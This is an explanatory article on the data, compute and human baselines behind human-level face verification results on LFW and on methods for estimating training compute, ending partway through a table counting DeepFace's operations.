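# The compute, data and engineering needed to reach human-level performance on narrow AI benchmarks

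## What does human level on a narrow benchmark mean, and what counts as its cost?

A narrow benchmark is a standard test of one well-defined job, such as deciding whether two photographs show the same person, transcribing speech or choosing moves in Go. A program reaches human level when its score equals that of a stated group of people on the same test. Since the early 2010s, programs have reached human level on many such tests, mostly by using neural networks trained on large collections of examples. These results imply little about general competence, since a network trained only to match faces can do nothing else.

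Each result required data, computation and people's working time. Forecasters want to know how much of each was used because a milestone, meaning a stated achievement whose date they try to predict, often can't be reached until somebody has enough of these resources. Past amounts also let them check whether similar tasks required similar resources, which is the usual basis for estimating what the next one will take.

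### Tests, training and operations

A benchmark consists of questions with known answers and a rule for scoring the replies. The best-known benchmark in face matching is Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), which Huang, Mattar and colleagues (2008) built from 13,233 web photographs of 5,749 people, many of them public figures. The task is to decide whether two photographs show the same person. LFW's creators call this pair matching, and most later authors call it face verification. The final score comes from 6,000 pairs.

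Developers build a program from the examples in a training set and score it on the questions in a separate test set. If they scored it on the training set, a program that had memorised every pair with its answer would get 100% and could still fail on any new face. Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, separated the people as well as the photographs, so nobody in their training pairs appeared in the test.

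A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called parameters, of which there may be thousands or many billions. Training sets their values. The training software feeds in an example, say a pair of photographs, and the network outputs a number for how likely they are to show the same person. The software compares that number with the right answer, works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each parameter would have made the error smaller, and shifts each one a little in the better direction. It then repeats this with more examples. One run through the whole training set is a pass, or epoch, and engineers commonly run many. After training, the parameters stay fixed while the network is tested. More training examples generally lead to a smaller test error, and the relation between the two is called the learning curve.

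All of this is done with additions and multiplications, which researchers can count. One such operation on decimal numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total over a training run is its training compute. For a given type of network, doubling the number of parameters, examples or passes roughly doubles the total. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, which makes very different numbers look alike. A chip that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second, a modest speed for current AI hardware, takes under three hours to perform 10¹⁸ FLOP, about four months for 10²¹ and more than three centuries for 10²⁴. A thousand such chips sharing the work could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months.

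### What goes on the bill

Examples and labels are separate expenses. A label is the correct answer that a person attaches to an example, and labeling photographs may be expensive even when collecting them costs almost nothing. Kumar and colleagues needed labels for 65 visible traits, such as beards and eyeglasses, and bought them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Three workers judged each image, and the researchers kept only unanimous answers. Within a month they had more than 125,000 usable labels from 6.5 million individual answers, for under $5,000, or about four cents per usable label.

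Training compute comes next, followed by test-time compute, which is the computation a finished program uses to answer a question or choose a move. Test-time compute is negligible for a single comparison of two faces, but it can be large for a game program that searches thousands of positions before each move. In that case, a low training compute figure understates the computation behind the result. Staff time is the time people spend designing the program, finding its faults and running it again. Converting all of these to money makes them comparable, but the figures go out of date as wages and chip prices change, whereas a count of photographs or FLOP keeps its meaning.

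It also matters which part of the work a quoted cost covers. Suppose four engineers spend a year on a program that tells ripe mangoes from unripe ones as well as an experienced picker does. Their pay comes to $600,000. They spend $90,000 on photographs and labels, and $50,000 on computation for experiments that failed or only guided later ones. The last training run, which produces the program described in their paper, costs $2,000. The final-run cost is $2,000, and the first-time cost, which covers everything the group spent, is $742,000. Three years later, an engineer elsewhere uses the published photographs and method, with newer chips, to build an equally good program in two weeks. The repeat cost is $6,500, made up of $6,000 in pay and $500 in computation.

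Each of these numbers is a correct cost for mango grading under some definition, and the largest is about 370 times the smallest. The later engineer spent less because the data were free, the chips were cheaper and the task was already known to be possible. Better methods might have reduced the cost further, a saving that researchers call algorithmic progress and count separately from savings on hardware. Forecasters need first-time costs to predict when a milestone will first be reached, and repeat costs to predict when the ability will be common. The final-run cost alone is not enough for either forecast.

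### Which people, looking at what?

Human level needs a definition too. For LFW, it came from Kumar and colleagues, who found no published figure for how well people did on the benchmark. For each of the 6,000 pairs, they asked ten different Mechanical Turk workers to rate their confidence that it showed one person, then averaged the ten ratings. They ran the test in three versions.

People scored 99.20% on the original photographs, or about 48 wrong answers in 6,000. When the researchers blacked out everything but the face and sometimes a little hair or neck, accuracy fell to 97.53%, or about 148 wrong answers, about three times as many as before. When they instead hid the face and showed only what surrounded it, people still scored 94.27%.

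People could score 94.27% without seeing the face because press photographs contain other clues. Two pictures of the same person might share a background, a sports ground or a press conference narrows down who is in the frame, and hair helps too. So 99.20% measures how well people match press photographs with every clue available, and 94.27% measures how well they do without the face. The 97.53% figure, for the face alone, comes closest to measuring how well people match faces. Kumar and colleagues concluded that programs should ignore everything outside the face, because background clues would raise scores on LFW without helping anywhere else. They masked the background in their own system, which reached 85.29%. A program that works from the face alone should be compared with people who do the same, and on that reasoning 97.53% became the score to beat.

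Later authors dropped the qualification. Lu and Tang (2014), in *Surpassing Human-Level Face Verification Performance on LFW with GaussianFace*, called 97.53% human-level performance and reported that their program had passed it with 98.52%. That score was about 59 pairs above the 97.53% figure, but about 41 pairs below the score of people who saw the whole photograph.

The 97.53% is probably higher than one typical worker would score, because the researchers averaged ten replies per pair. Some workers must also have recognized some of the public figures. People do much worse with strangers' faces. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) puts the average person's error rate on such comparisons at 20 to 30%, around ten times the rate on LFW's cropped faces. Part of that gap must come from harder pairs, but it still shows that a human score on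 one test is a poor guide to human performance elsewhere.

Towler and colleagues also compared several kinds of people and ten open-source neural networks on a test of 20 difficult comparisons, which a European network of forensic institutes had drawn up in 2018 to check its members' skills. The scores are areas under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher "same person" rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair. Guessing gives 50%.

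| Who took the test | Number | Mean accuracy (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Novices: students, and police officers with no experience of the work | 106 | 76.2% |
| Open-source neural networks | 10 | 87.6% |
| Super-recognizers: people with an exceptional natural ability | 37 | 88.0% |
| Forensic examiners working alone | 16 | 91.0% |
| Forensic laboratories answering as teams | 19 | 97.4% |

The networks, the super-recognizers and the examiners working alone differed by no more than chance could explain. A developer could therefore have matched the average layperson, or a trained individual, by downloading one of these networks, and repeating the result this way would have cost almost nothing. The network would still have fallen well short of a laboratory's pooled judgement. The human scores also took time to produce, with examiners reporting an average of 8.7 hours on the 20 pairs and super-recognizers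 1.1 hours.

How much more data a higher bar requires depends on the learning curve. Suppose that halving a program's error takes ten times the data. Going from 148 errors on LFW (the cropped-face score) to 48 (the whole-photograph score) would then take about forty times the data, for a gain of 1.67 percentage points. The rate is invented, but on any curve of this kind the last few points take the most data.

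### How to collect a human score

Recent benchmarks differ widely in which people they test. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems judge what research experiments to run, used 24 researchers with direct experience of the subject and paid them for 4 to 16 hours of reading before they began. At least two researchers attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) tested 517 online participants on puzzles and defines "human" performance as the 80th-percentile score on each puzzle. The stated reason is that low scores often reflected lack of effort. This combined baseline may still be higher than most participants' overall performance, since few will do that well on every puzzle.

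*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The people and the program would get the same instructions, answer format and tools. The program's score would be a percentile, the share of the sample it outperforms. This seems the most useful form for a forecaster, who can compare the program with the median or the 99th percentile, depending on the question. The method would not work for a job like forensic face matching, because a general sample would contain hardly any experts.

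Human scores can depend heavily on the test conditions as well as on who is tested. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *HumanVQA* for visual question answering, in which a person or a program answers a question about an image. Their 153 participants worked on 960 items from ten existing benchmarks. They saw each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and saw the question either before or after the image. Accuracy was 66.9% when they saw the image briefly and the question afterwards, and 81.0% when they saw the question first and had unlimited time. On one benchmark, the difference between conditions reached 24 points. Of 20 AI models that answered the same items, 13 scored higher than people in the harder condition and 6 scored higher than people in the easier one.

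Most published human scores come without a description of such conditions. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of this type and found that 52 gave no human score and more than a quarter gave one without the number of participants. One paper stated a time limit and one gave the screen resolution. Participants also could not match some published scores under controlled conditions. V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, was published with a human accuracy of 98.95%, but participants in the new study reached at most 60.6%, even with only two answers to choose from. The comparison is rough because they saw only a sample of the items, and some details may have been too small to make out on the screen. Kang and colleagues recommend showing the question first, letting people look as long as they like, giving people and models identical items and answer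 options, allowing zoom where detail matters, and reporting all these conditions.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, has similar requirements. A developer should state how many people took the test, their qualifications, how they were recruited and under what conditions they worked, along with any important difference from the test the model took. A developer with no human baseline should explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or unfeasible. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' reports from that spring with the standard and found noticeable gaps. A paper that omits these details may state its training compute exactly, but readers still won't know how strong a human baseline the model reached.

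### Forensic examiners and algorithms

Face matching has better human comparisons than most tasks. *Human-Machine Comparison for Cross-Race Face Verification* (Jeckeln, Marquis and colleagues, 2023) reports that by 2007 algorithms were already more accurate than ordinary people on frontal photographs taken under controlled conditions. *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) compared algorithms with professionals. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Phillips works, the study had 184 participants: 87 trained facial examiners, 13 super-recognizers, and a control group of 53 fingerprint examiners and 31 students. They rated 20 pairs of faces that the team had picked for being extremely hard.

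Four neural networks built between 2015 and 2017 took the same test, and the newest scored above the median examiner. Phillips said the best algorithm three years earlier would have been about level with an untrained student. Averaging the ratings of several examiners gave much better results than individual examiners did alone. Combining one examiner with the best algorithm gave better results than combining two examiners.

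Algorithms have since moved well past that point. Jeckeln and colleagues gave the same 20 pairs to two commercial systems that ranked near the top of NIST's continuing tests in 2022 and 2023. Neither made an error, so the 2018 test can no longer distinguish a very good system from a better one. Untrained people had a median AUC of 0.604 on those pairs, not far above guessing. The researchers also assembled a new set of 20 pairs, half of Black and half of White faces, that both people and ArcFace had got wrong. ArcFace is an open-source network that was among the best when it appeared in 2019. Both commercial systems were perfect on these pairs too. Each set has only 20 pairs, and all the photographs in the new set were frontal, so the result doesn't establish how the systems compare with people on blurred images or odd angles.

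A forecaster who predicted when face recognition would reach human level could therefore have been right with 2007, 2014 or 2018, depending on which photographs and which people the forecast specified for the comparison.

NIST's own ranking uses a much stricter test with no human participants. It measures how often an algorithm misses a true match when its threshold is set to wrongly match only about one in a million pairs of different people. In August 2020 the leading algorithms missed between 0.25 and 0.35% of true matches on visa photographs at that setting, and about as few on police mugshots at a looser one, according to Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*. By March 2026 the ranking had grown to more than 350 algorithms. A newcomer in 112th place missed 1.08% on border-crossing photographs at the one-in-a-million setting,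 according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. More than a hundred algorithms now reach an accuracy that would have been remarkable a decade ago, but the ranking doesn't measure what they cost to train.

Nobody is likely to produce a comparable human figure. Estimating a false match rate of one in a million would require people to judge millions of pairs. The forensic examiners in Towler and colleagues' study took about 26 minutes a pair, and at that pace one examiner would need more than 200 working years to judge a million pairs.

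## How much data and compute did human-level face verification take?

Between 2014 and 2016, several groups built programs that approached or passed the human score of 97.53% on LFW's cropped faces. The best-known systems scored within three percentage points of one another, but their training sets ranged from about 200,000 photographs to about 200 million. Most of the groups published little about the computation they used.

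### How DeepFace compares two faces

*DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014) described a system trained on photographs from Facebook. The software first finds the face, along with six points at the eyes, nose and mouth. It shifts, rotates and scales the picture until those points lie at fixed positions. This centres the face and makes it upright, but can't correct for a head turned to one side. To do that, the software finds 67 more points and matches them to the same points on a generic three-dimensional head, which the researchers made by averaging a set of 3D scans. The match gives the camera's angle relative to the head. The software then redraws the photograph, triangle by triangle, as if the person were facing the camera.

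The redrawn face, 152 pixels on each side, goes into a neural network of nine layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. The early layers are mostly convolutional: a small grid of parameters, called a filter, slides across the picture and responds wherever a certain pattern occurs, such as an edge. Because each filter is used at every position, these layers have few parameters, although they do most of the computation. The next three layers have separate filters for every position. This makes sense only because the alignment puts the eyes in the same place in every picture, so some filters can be tuned to eyes and others to mouths. The network has more than 120 million parameters, over 95% of them in these three layers and the two after them. Separate filters add no computation but need more training examples, and Taigman and colleagues write that they could use them only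 because their dataset was large.

The network trained on single photographs rather than pairs, learning to identify which of 4,030 people each photograph showed. The training set held 4.4 million labelled photographs, roughly 800 to 1,200 of each person. Human labellers had supplied the names, and the researchers estimated that about 3% were wrong. Nobody in the training set also appeared in LFW, according to a check of the names. After training, the researchers removed the last layer, which identifies the person, and used the list of numbers produced by the layer before it to describe any face, including those of people outside the training set. Two photographs count as the same person if their lists are similar enough.

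Training took three days, for about 15 passes through the data. The researchers held back 5% of the photographs for testing, so the network processed some 63 million images, or about 240 a second. They don't state how many GPUs they used, so the total FLOP can only be estimated. Once trained, the system processes a photograph in a third of a second on one core of a 2.2 GHz processor.

### One network against the ensemble

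DeepFace has several scores on LFW, which used different amounts of LFW training data. One network scored 95.92% with no training on LFW, by directly comparing the two faces' lists of numbers. Its score rose to 97.00% when Taigman and colleagues used 5,400 of LFW's labelled pairs in each round of testing to learn how much weight to give each number.

The better-known 97.35% came from an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs the researchers combined. Adding two networks that received differently prepared versions of the photographs brought the score to 97.15%. Adding a version of the first network retrained to judge pairs brought it to 97.25%. LFW had too few photographs for that retraining, so the researchers collected about three million photographs of another 100,000 people, 30 per person. Four more copies of the original network, each trained from different random starting parameters,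 brought the score to 97.35%. Seven of the ensemble's networks needed their own training runs, which would have taken three weeks in total if each took three days on the same machine. The ensemble got 21 more pairs right than the single network.

The DeepFace ensemble made about 159 errors on the 6,000 pairs, 11 more than people made on the cropped faces. Its standard error, which measures how much a score would typically shift with a different sample of pairs, was 0.25 percentage points, or 15 pairs. The gap is smaller than that, so this test does not show a clear difference between the ensemble and people. The single network made 32 more errors than people, nearly twice its standard error of 17 pairs. DeepFace could fairly be called the first program to match people on LFW, although its score was slightly below theirs.

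### What less data would have cost

Taigman and colleagues also trained the network on subsets of the dataset that included all 4,030 people but fewer photographs of each. They measured error as the share of held-back Facebook photographs in which the network picked the wrong person.

| Share of the data | Photographs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.44 million | 20.7% |
| 20% | 0.88 million | 15.1% |
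| 50% | 2.2 million | 10.9% |
| 100% | 4.4 million | 8.7% |

The first doubling of the photographs cut the error by 27% and the last by 20%, so the gains shrank slightly. If the rate of the last doubling held, halving the error again would take about nine times as many photographs, or nearly 40 million. Picking one person out of 4,030 is a different task from judging whether two photographs show the same person, so these percentages don't translate into LFW scores. But the network was still improving at the full size of the dataset, and Taigman and colleagues concluded that a larger one would help.

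A second experiment varied the number of people instead. The error was 7.0% with 1,500 people and 1.5 million photographs, and 8.7% with the full set of 4,030 people. This does not contradict the first result, because the extra photographs came with extra people, and choosing among 4,030 names is harder than choosing among 1,500.

Design mattered about as much as the amount of data. A network missing one convolutional layer had an 11.2% error rate when trained on all the photographs, about the same as the full network trained on half of them. Without any alignment, accuracy on LFW fell to 87.9%.

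An older approach had also come close with much less data. The best earlier system in Taigman and colleagues' comparison was published in 2013 and scored 96.33% using 99,773 photographs of 2,995 people. It relied on hand-designed features rather than a neural network. DeepFace's single network used 44 times as many photographs and got 40 more pairs right.

### GaussianFace: past the human score with hand-designed features

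Lu and Tang's GaussianFace, which passed 97.53% in April 2014, belongs to that older approach and uses learning only in its later steps. It first cuts each face into small overlapping squares and describes each square using local binary patterns, a hand-designed method that records whether pixels are brighter or darker than their neighbours.

Those steps use a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts the answer for a new case from its resemblance to cases with known answers. If a new pair of photographs resembles many training pairs in which both photographs show the same person, the program classifies it as a match. The result therefore depends on how the program measures resemblance. Lu and Tang tuned this measure on several collections of photographs at once, on the assumption that one good measure should work for collections that vary in different ways. A measure that works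 both for photographs taken under changing lights and for photographs taken years apart can't depend much on lighting or age.

They used four source datasets besides LFW's own training photographs:

- Multi-PIE, with 337 people photographed from 15 angles under 19 kinds of lighting
- MORPH, with 55,000 photographs of more than 13,000 people aged 16 to 77
- about 40,000 web photographs of 3,261 people
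- about 5,000 everyday photographs of 400 people

From each they drew 20,000 pairs showing the same person and 20,000 showing different people, or 160,000 pairs in total.

Lu and Tang tested the part of the system that turns photographs into descriptions, using different numbers of sources. With LFW's training data alone, it scored 89.33%. As they added the other sources one by one, the score rose to 91.04%, 93.31%, 95.62% and 97.79%. A Gaussian mixture model, a standard statistical method, started at 86.63% and reached only 89.21% with the same additions. The extra data therefore removed about four fifths of the errors made by Lu and Tang's method, compared with about a fifth for the Gaussian mixture model. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, because each new source also added 40,000 pairs. With a second component that makes the final decision, the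 complete system scored 98.52%.

Lu and Tang don't report training time or hardware, so the amount of computation is unknown. They say only that training still takes a long time and needs a lot of memory. This is because a Gaussian process compares every training example with every other, so 40,000 pairs from one source make a table of 1.6 billion comparisons. Lu and Tang reduced the work by comparing examples with a smaller set of representative ones, and they suggest that graphics chips might speed it up further. GaussianFace shows that human-level performance was possible without millions of photographs, but it can't show that little computation was enough.

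### DeepID2: 200,000 photographs and 200 networks

Later in 2014, *Deep Learning Face Representation by Joint Identification-Verification* (Sun, Wang and Tang) reached 99.15% using neural networks and 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, about 1/22 as many photographs as in DeepFace's main training set. This accuracy was only three pairs short of the 99.20% that people scored on the uncropped photographs.

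The system, DeepID2, trains its networks on two tasks at once. In the first, each network learns to pick the right person from a list of 8,192, much as DeepFace's network does. In the second, the training software takes photographs two at a time and adjusts the parameters so that descriptions of the same person become more alike and descriptions of different people stay apart. The first task teaches a network what distinguishes one face from another, but descriptions of the same face can still vary widely as long as they lead to the right name, and the second task reduces this variation. In a test with one network, adding the second task raised accuracy from 92.73% to 95.12%, which removed a third of the errors without new photographs.

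The rest of the gain came from using many networks. Sun and colleagues trained 200 of them, each on a different part of the face or at a different scale, and selected the most useful descriptions. Accuracy was 95.43% with one patch, 97.28% with two, 98.55% with eight and 98.97% with 25. Combining seven such groups raised it to 99.15%. With two patches, the system was within 15 pairs of the human score on cropped faces.

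DeepID2 may have used more computation to make up for having less data, but how much more is unknown because Sun and colleagues give no training time. Each network is small, with an input of about 55 by 47 pixels, so training 200 of them did not necessarily take 200 times as much computation as training DeepFace's. The paper reports that the trained system produces the 25 descriptions of a face in 35 milliseconds on a single graphics card.

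### Human level on one graphics card

Facebook kept its photographs private, and outsiders had nothing comparable until researchers released CASIA-WebFace in 2014, with 494,414 photographs of 10,575 people. In *Unconstrained Still/Video-Based Face Verification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), Chen, Ranjan and colleagues removed the people who also appeared in another of their tests and trained on the remaining 490,356 photographs.

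Their smaller network has about five million parameters, a twenty-fourth as many as DeepFace. It trained from scratch in about four days on an Nvidia Titan X graphics card and scored 97.7%. That is ten pairs above the human score, but the reported spread between rounds of testing was 0.8 points, so the two are effectively tied. A larger network trained in 20 hours and scored 96.8%. Combined, with a learned measure of similarity, the two networks reached 98.33%. This system has the clearest account of its hardware of any covered here. By that account, the final training runs needed to reach human level on LFW, two years after DeepFace, took roughly five days on hardware that a student could own.

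Chen and colleagues trained the larger network in 20 hours, but unlike the four-day network, it started from the parameters of AlexNet, which others had already trained to classify photographs of objects. The reported totals exclude the photographs and computation used to train AlexNet.

On IJB-A, a benchmark with extreme angles and poor lighting, the combined system still missed about 11% of true matches at a threshold that wrongly accepted 1% of different-person comparisons.

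For *Deep Face Recognition* (2015), Parkhi, Vedaldi and Zisserman assembled 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 people, which they intended to release to other researchers. They used the photographs to train a single deep network, usually called VGG Face, which scored 98.95%, or about 63 errors. DeepID2, which combined many networks, made about 51 errors, so the simpler design came close to its accuracy but used about 13 times as many photographs.

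### FaceNet and the flattening curve

Google trained FaceNet, also from 2015, on 100 to 200 million photographs of about eight million people. Training took 1,000 to 2,000 hours on a cluster of CPUs. FaceNet reached 99.63% on LFW, or about 22 errors. Parkhi and colleagues list it at 98.87% without an extra alignment step, slightly below VGG Face. FaceNet's training time can't be compared with DeepFace's three days without knowing how many processors each group used.

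Google's developers also measured how accuracy depended on the number of photographs. The scores below are the share of same-person pairs that the network accepted at a fixed, low rate of false matches.

| Training photographs | True matches accepted | True matches missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 million | 76.3% | 23.7% |
| 26 million | 85.1% | 14.9% |
| 52 million | 85.1% | 14.9% |
| 260 million | 86.2% | 13.8% |

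The FaceNet paper described the first tenfold increase in training data, to 26 million photographs, as reducing error by 60%. Its own figures imply a reduction of about 37%, since misses fell from 23.7% to 14.9%. A forecaster who relied on the 60% figure would overestimate the benefit of the next tenfold increase, to 260 million photographs, which removed only 7% of the remaining misses.

DeepFace's experiments with smaller training sets cover the range just below this one. Going from 0.44 million to 4.4 million photographs removed 58% of the errors. The two groups used different networks and tests, so their percentages don't form one curve, but both series suggest that each increase in data brings a smaller return. Facebook's follow-up, *Web-Scale Training for Face Identification* (2015), also found that performance may saturate as the number of training examples grows, and proposed choosing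 examples more carefully instead of drawing them at random. Parkhi and colleagues list the resulting system with 500 million photographs, five networks and an accuracy of 98.37%. That is better than DeepFace but worse than DeepID2, which used about 1/2,500 as many photographs as Facebook's system.

### The systems side by side

The table gives the figures for each system, with its errors on LFW's 6,000 pairs. A dash means no training time is available for comparison.

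| System | Training images | People | Hardware time | LFW accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFace, one network | 4.4 million | 4,030 | 3 days, number of graphics chips not stated | 97.00% | 180 |
| DeepFace, ensemble | 4.4 million, plus about 3 million | 4,030, plus 100,000 | – | 97.35% | 159 |
| GaussianFace | 160,000 pairs, plus LFW training data | about 17,000 | –, "long" | 98.52% | 89 |
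| DeepID2 | 202,599 | 10,177 | – | 99.15% | 51 |
| VGG Face | 2.6 million | 2,622 | – | 98.95% | 63 |
| FaceNet | 100–200 million | about 8 million | 1,000–2,000 hours on a CPU cluster | 99.63% | 22 |
| Chen and colleagues, one network | 490,356 | 10,548 | about 4 days on a Titan X | 97.7% | 138 |
| Chen and colleagues, two networks | 490,356 | 10,548 | about 5 days on a Titan X | 98.33% | 100 |

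Second-hand reports of these numbers can be unreliable. Chen and colleagues say FaceNet was trained on 260 million photographs, the largest set in Google's data experiment, while Parkhi and colleagues say 200 million. They also differ on whether DeepFace's ensemble had seven networks or three. Small differences near the top of the table mean little, because LFW contains some wrong labels and, according to Parkhi and colleagues, only the developers of one later version of DeepID corrected them before scoring it.

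### Why did one score need such different amounts of data?

The number of photographs needed depended on the method. Several groups trained on the same 494,414 photographs in CASIA-WebFace, and their scores ranged from 95.31% (about 281 errors) to 98.23% (about 106) entirely because their methods differed.

The datasets differ in how many people they contain and how many photographs they have of each. DeepFace and VGG Face had about a thousand photographs per person, whereas DeepID2 had 20 and FaceNet about 25. LFW tests a program on people it wasn't trained on, so a network has to learn which features distinguish people in general, and the thousandth photograph of someone it already recognises probably adds little. When Sun and colleagues increased the number of people in training from 32 to 8,192, accuracy kept rising, with no sign of levelling off at 8,192.

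The type of photograph also matters. DeepID2 was trained on web pictures of celebrities, which is also what LFW contains. DeepFace was trained on ordinary people's snapshots, which vary more in quality, lighting and expression. Taigman and colleagues note that accuracy drops considerably when training and test photographs come from different sources. DeepFace may have needed part of its larger dataset to overcome that mismatch, which would make it a better system for Facebook, though its LFW score would not reflect this.

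Part of the need for data came from how the networks were designed. DeepFace had 120 million parameters, which took many examples to train, and Chen and colleagues matched its accuracy with five million parameters. FaceNet learned its measure of similarity directly from triplets, each with two photographs of one person and one of somebody else. Chen and colleagues say this method requires a huge amount of data, and they avoided it by training their network to name people first and learning the similarity measure afterwards.

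None of these papers shows how much each factor contributed, because the systems differ in all the factors at once. For forecasting, the amount of data used by the first system to reach a milestone is a poor estimate of the minimum needed. DeepFace used 4.4 million photographs in early 2014, and by the end of that year another system had reached human level with about a twentieth as many.

### Rendering new photographs from old ones

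Software can also generate some of the training images. In *Do We Really Need to Collect Millions of Faces*, Masi, Trãn and colleagues (2016) made new versions of the 494,414 pictures in CASIA-WebFace. They fitted a three-dimensional head to each face and rendered it from the front, half turned and nearly in profile, using one of ten scanned head shapes picked at random for each view. They also made a closed-mouth version of each picture. The training set grew to 2,472,070 images, but the number of people stayed at 10,575, and nobody had to label the new images.

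Trained on the real photographs alone, their network scored 95.31% on LFW. Adding images of the faces from new angles raised this to 97.01%, and also adding new head shapes and expressions raised it to 98.06%. Errors fell from about 281 to 116, taking the network from well below the human score to above it. On IJB-A, where faces turn away from the camera more often, the network went from finding 75.0% of true matches to 88.1% at a false match rate of 1%, and most of that gain came from the new angles.

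DeepFace had used a three-dimensional head model to turn every face to the front, so that the network would have less variation to learn. Masi and colleagues instead used one to add variation, so that the network would learn to ignore it. Both methods used knowledge of head shape in place of some training photographs.

The saving is smaller than the number of real photographs suggests. Chen and colleagues got 97.7% from nearly the same pictures without rendering, so part of the improvement Masi and colleagues got from rendering made up for a weak starting point. Masi and colleagues also started with a network that others had trained on a large collection of object photographs, and their rendering software relied on head scans and a facial-point detector that other researchers had built. They caution that it is difficult to compare their system directly with those trained on millions of faces,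 because the companies behind the largest ones released neither their code nor their data.

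## How are training costs reported, and how is compute estimated when a paper leaves it out?

Chen and colleagues reported which graphics card they used and how long it ran. Most of the face verification papers report less, so anyone comparing the computation used to train two such systems usually has to estimate it from other details. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has the largest public collection of these estimates, in a database that covers more than 3,700 AI models. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes the methods, and other researchers widely reuse the results.

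### Two ways to reach a total

One method estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, each chip's peak speed and the utilisation, which is the fraction of that peak the chips achieve. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. In large training runs, utilisation is typically 30 to 50%.

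Epoch AI uses ImageGPT, an image-generating network that OpenAI described in 2020, as a worked example. OpenAI reported that training one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days. A V100-day is one Nvidia V100 chip running for a day. The chip's peak speed is 125 trillion FLOP a second with 16-bit numbers, so at 30% utilisation the total is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Both the number format and the utilisation are assumptions, and a chip can be several times faster in one format than in another.

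The other method is to count the arithmetic operations in a forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to answer, and multiply by three, by the number of training examples, and by the number of passes through them. Multiplying by three adds the work of correcting the parameters. After each forward pass, the training software traces the error back through the layers and calculates how it depends on each layer's inputs and on each layer's parameters. Each of those two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass.

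For a language model, the count is about six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in training. Processing the token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations. The two methods give similar estimates for Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023. Epoch AI multiplies 70 billion parameters by two trillion tokens by six and gets 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The hardware method, with 1.72 million chip-hours and an assumed utilisation of 40%, gives 7.7 × 10²³.

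Epoch AI's staff prefer counting operations when they have the details, because then they don't have to guess utilisation. Two of their conventions matter for narrow tasks. They count a multiplication followed by an addition as two FLOP, whereas many papers count the pair as one. They also include the compute used to train any network the developers started from. The total for Chen and colleagues' larger network, which trained for only 20 hours, would therefore include AlexNet's training compute.

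When a developer publishes neither the design nor the hardware, Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models where both are known, then reads off the compute that matches the new model's score. Any study of how much compute a score requires has to exclude these estimates, because they were derived from scores. Epoch AI gives the same warning and labels these records so that users can remove them.

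### How wrong can an estimate be?

Every record in the database has a confidence label that represents a 90% interval. "Confident" means that the true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 30. For example, a speculative estimate of 10¹⁸ FLOP has an interval from about 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

A small omission can cause an estimate to lose its "Confident" label. Epoch AI labels MedBERT "Likely" because its developers reported training it for one week on one V100 but didn't report the number format or whether they used the chip's special circuits for matrix arithmetic. These details could change the total by a factor of four. Epoch AI notes that its speculative records include models whose developers disclosed only that training took "months" or used "trillions" of data points. Other speculative records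 rely on leaks.

These intervals are too wide for comparing two similar systems, but they can still be useful for comparing very different ones. DeepFace and a large language model of the 2020s differ in training compute by a factor of millions, so an error by a factor of three or even thirty hardly affects that comparison.

### Counting DeepFace's operations

Taigman and colleagues describe DeepFace in enough detail for a count. A convolutional layer performs one multiplication and one addition for every number in a filter, for every filter, at every position where the filter lands. Its cost in FLOP is therefore

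2 × filter height × filter width × input channels × number of filters × output positions.

Channels are the grids of numbers that make up a picture. A colour photograph has three, for red, green and blue, and a network layer with 32 filters produces 32. The formula for convolutions in Epoch AI's guide leaves out the filter's height and width and squares the picture's height and width instead. Applied literally to DeepFace's first layer, it gives 102 billion FLOP, about 220 times too many.

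The sizes of the picture and the filter determine the number of positions. For example, a filter 11 pixels wide fits at 142 positions across a picture 152 pixels wide. Martin Thoma's online summary of the DeepFace paper lists the output size of each layer, and the sizes agree with this arithmetic. The table counts multiply-adds, each of which is one multiplication and one addition.

| Layer | Calculation | Multiply-adds per image |
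|---|---|---|
| C1, convolutional | 142 × 142 positions × 32 filters × (11 × 11 × 3) | 234 million |
| C3, convolutional | 63 × 63 positions × 16 filters × (9 × 9 × 32) | 165 million |
| L4, separate filters at each position | 55 × 55 positions × 16 filters × (9 × 9 × 16) | 63 million |
| L5, separate filters | 25 × 25 positions × 16 filters × (7 × 7 × 16) | 8 million |
| L6, separate filters | 21 × 21 positions × 16 filters × (5 × 5 × 16) | 3 million |
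| F7, fully connected | 7,056 inputs × 4,096 outputs | 29 million |
| F8, fully connected | 4,096 inputs × 4,030 people | 17 million |

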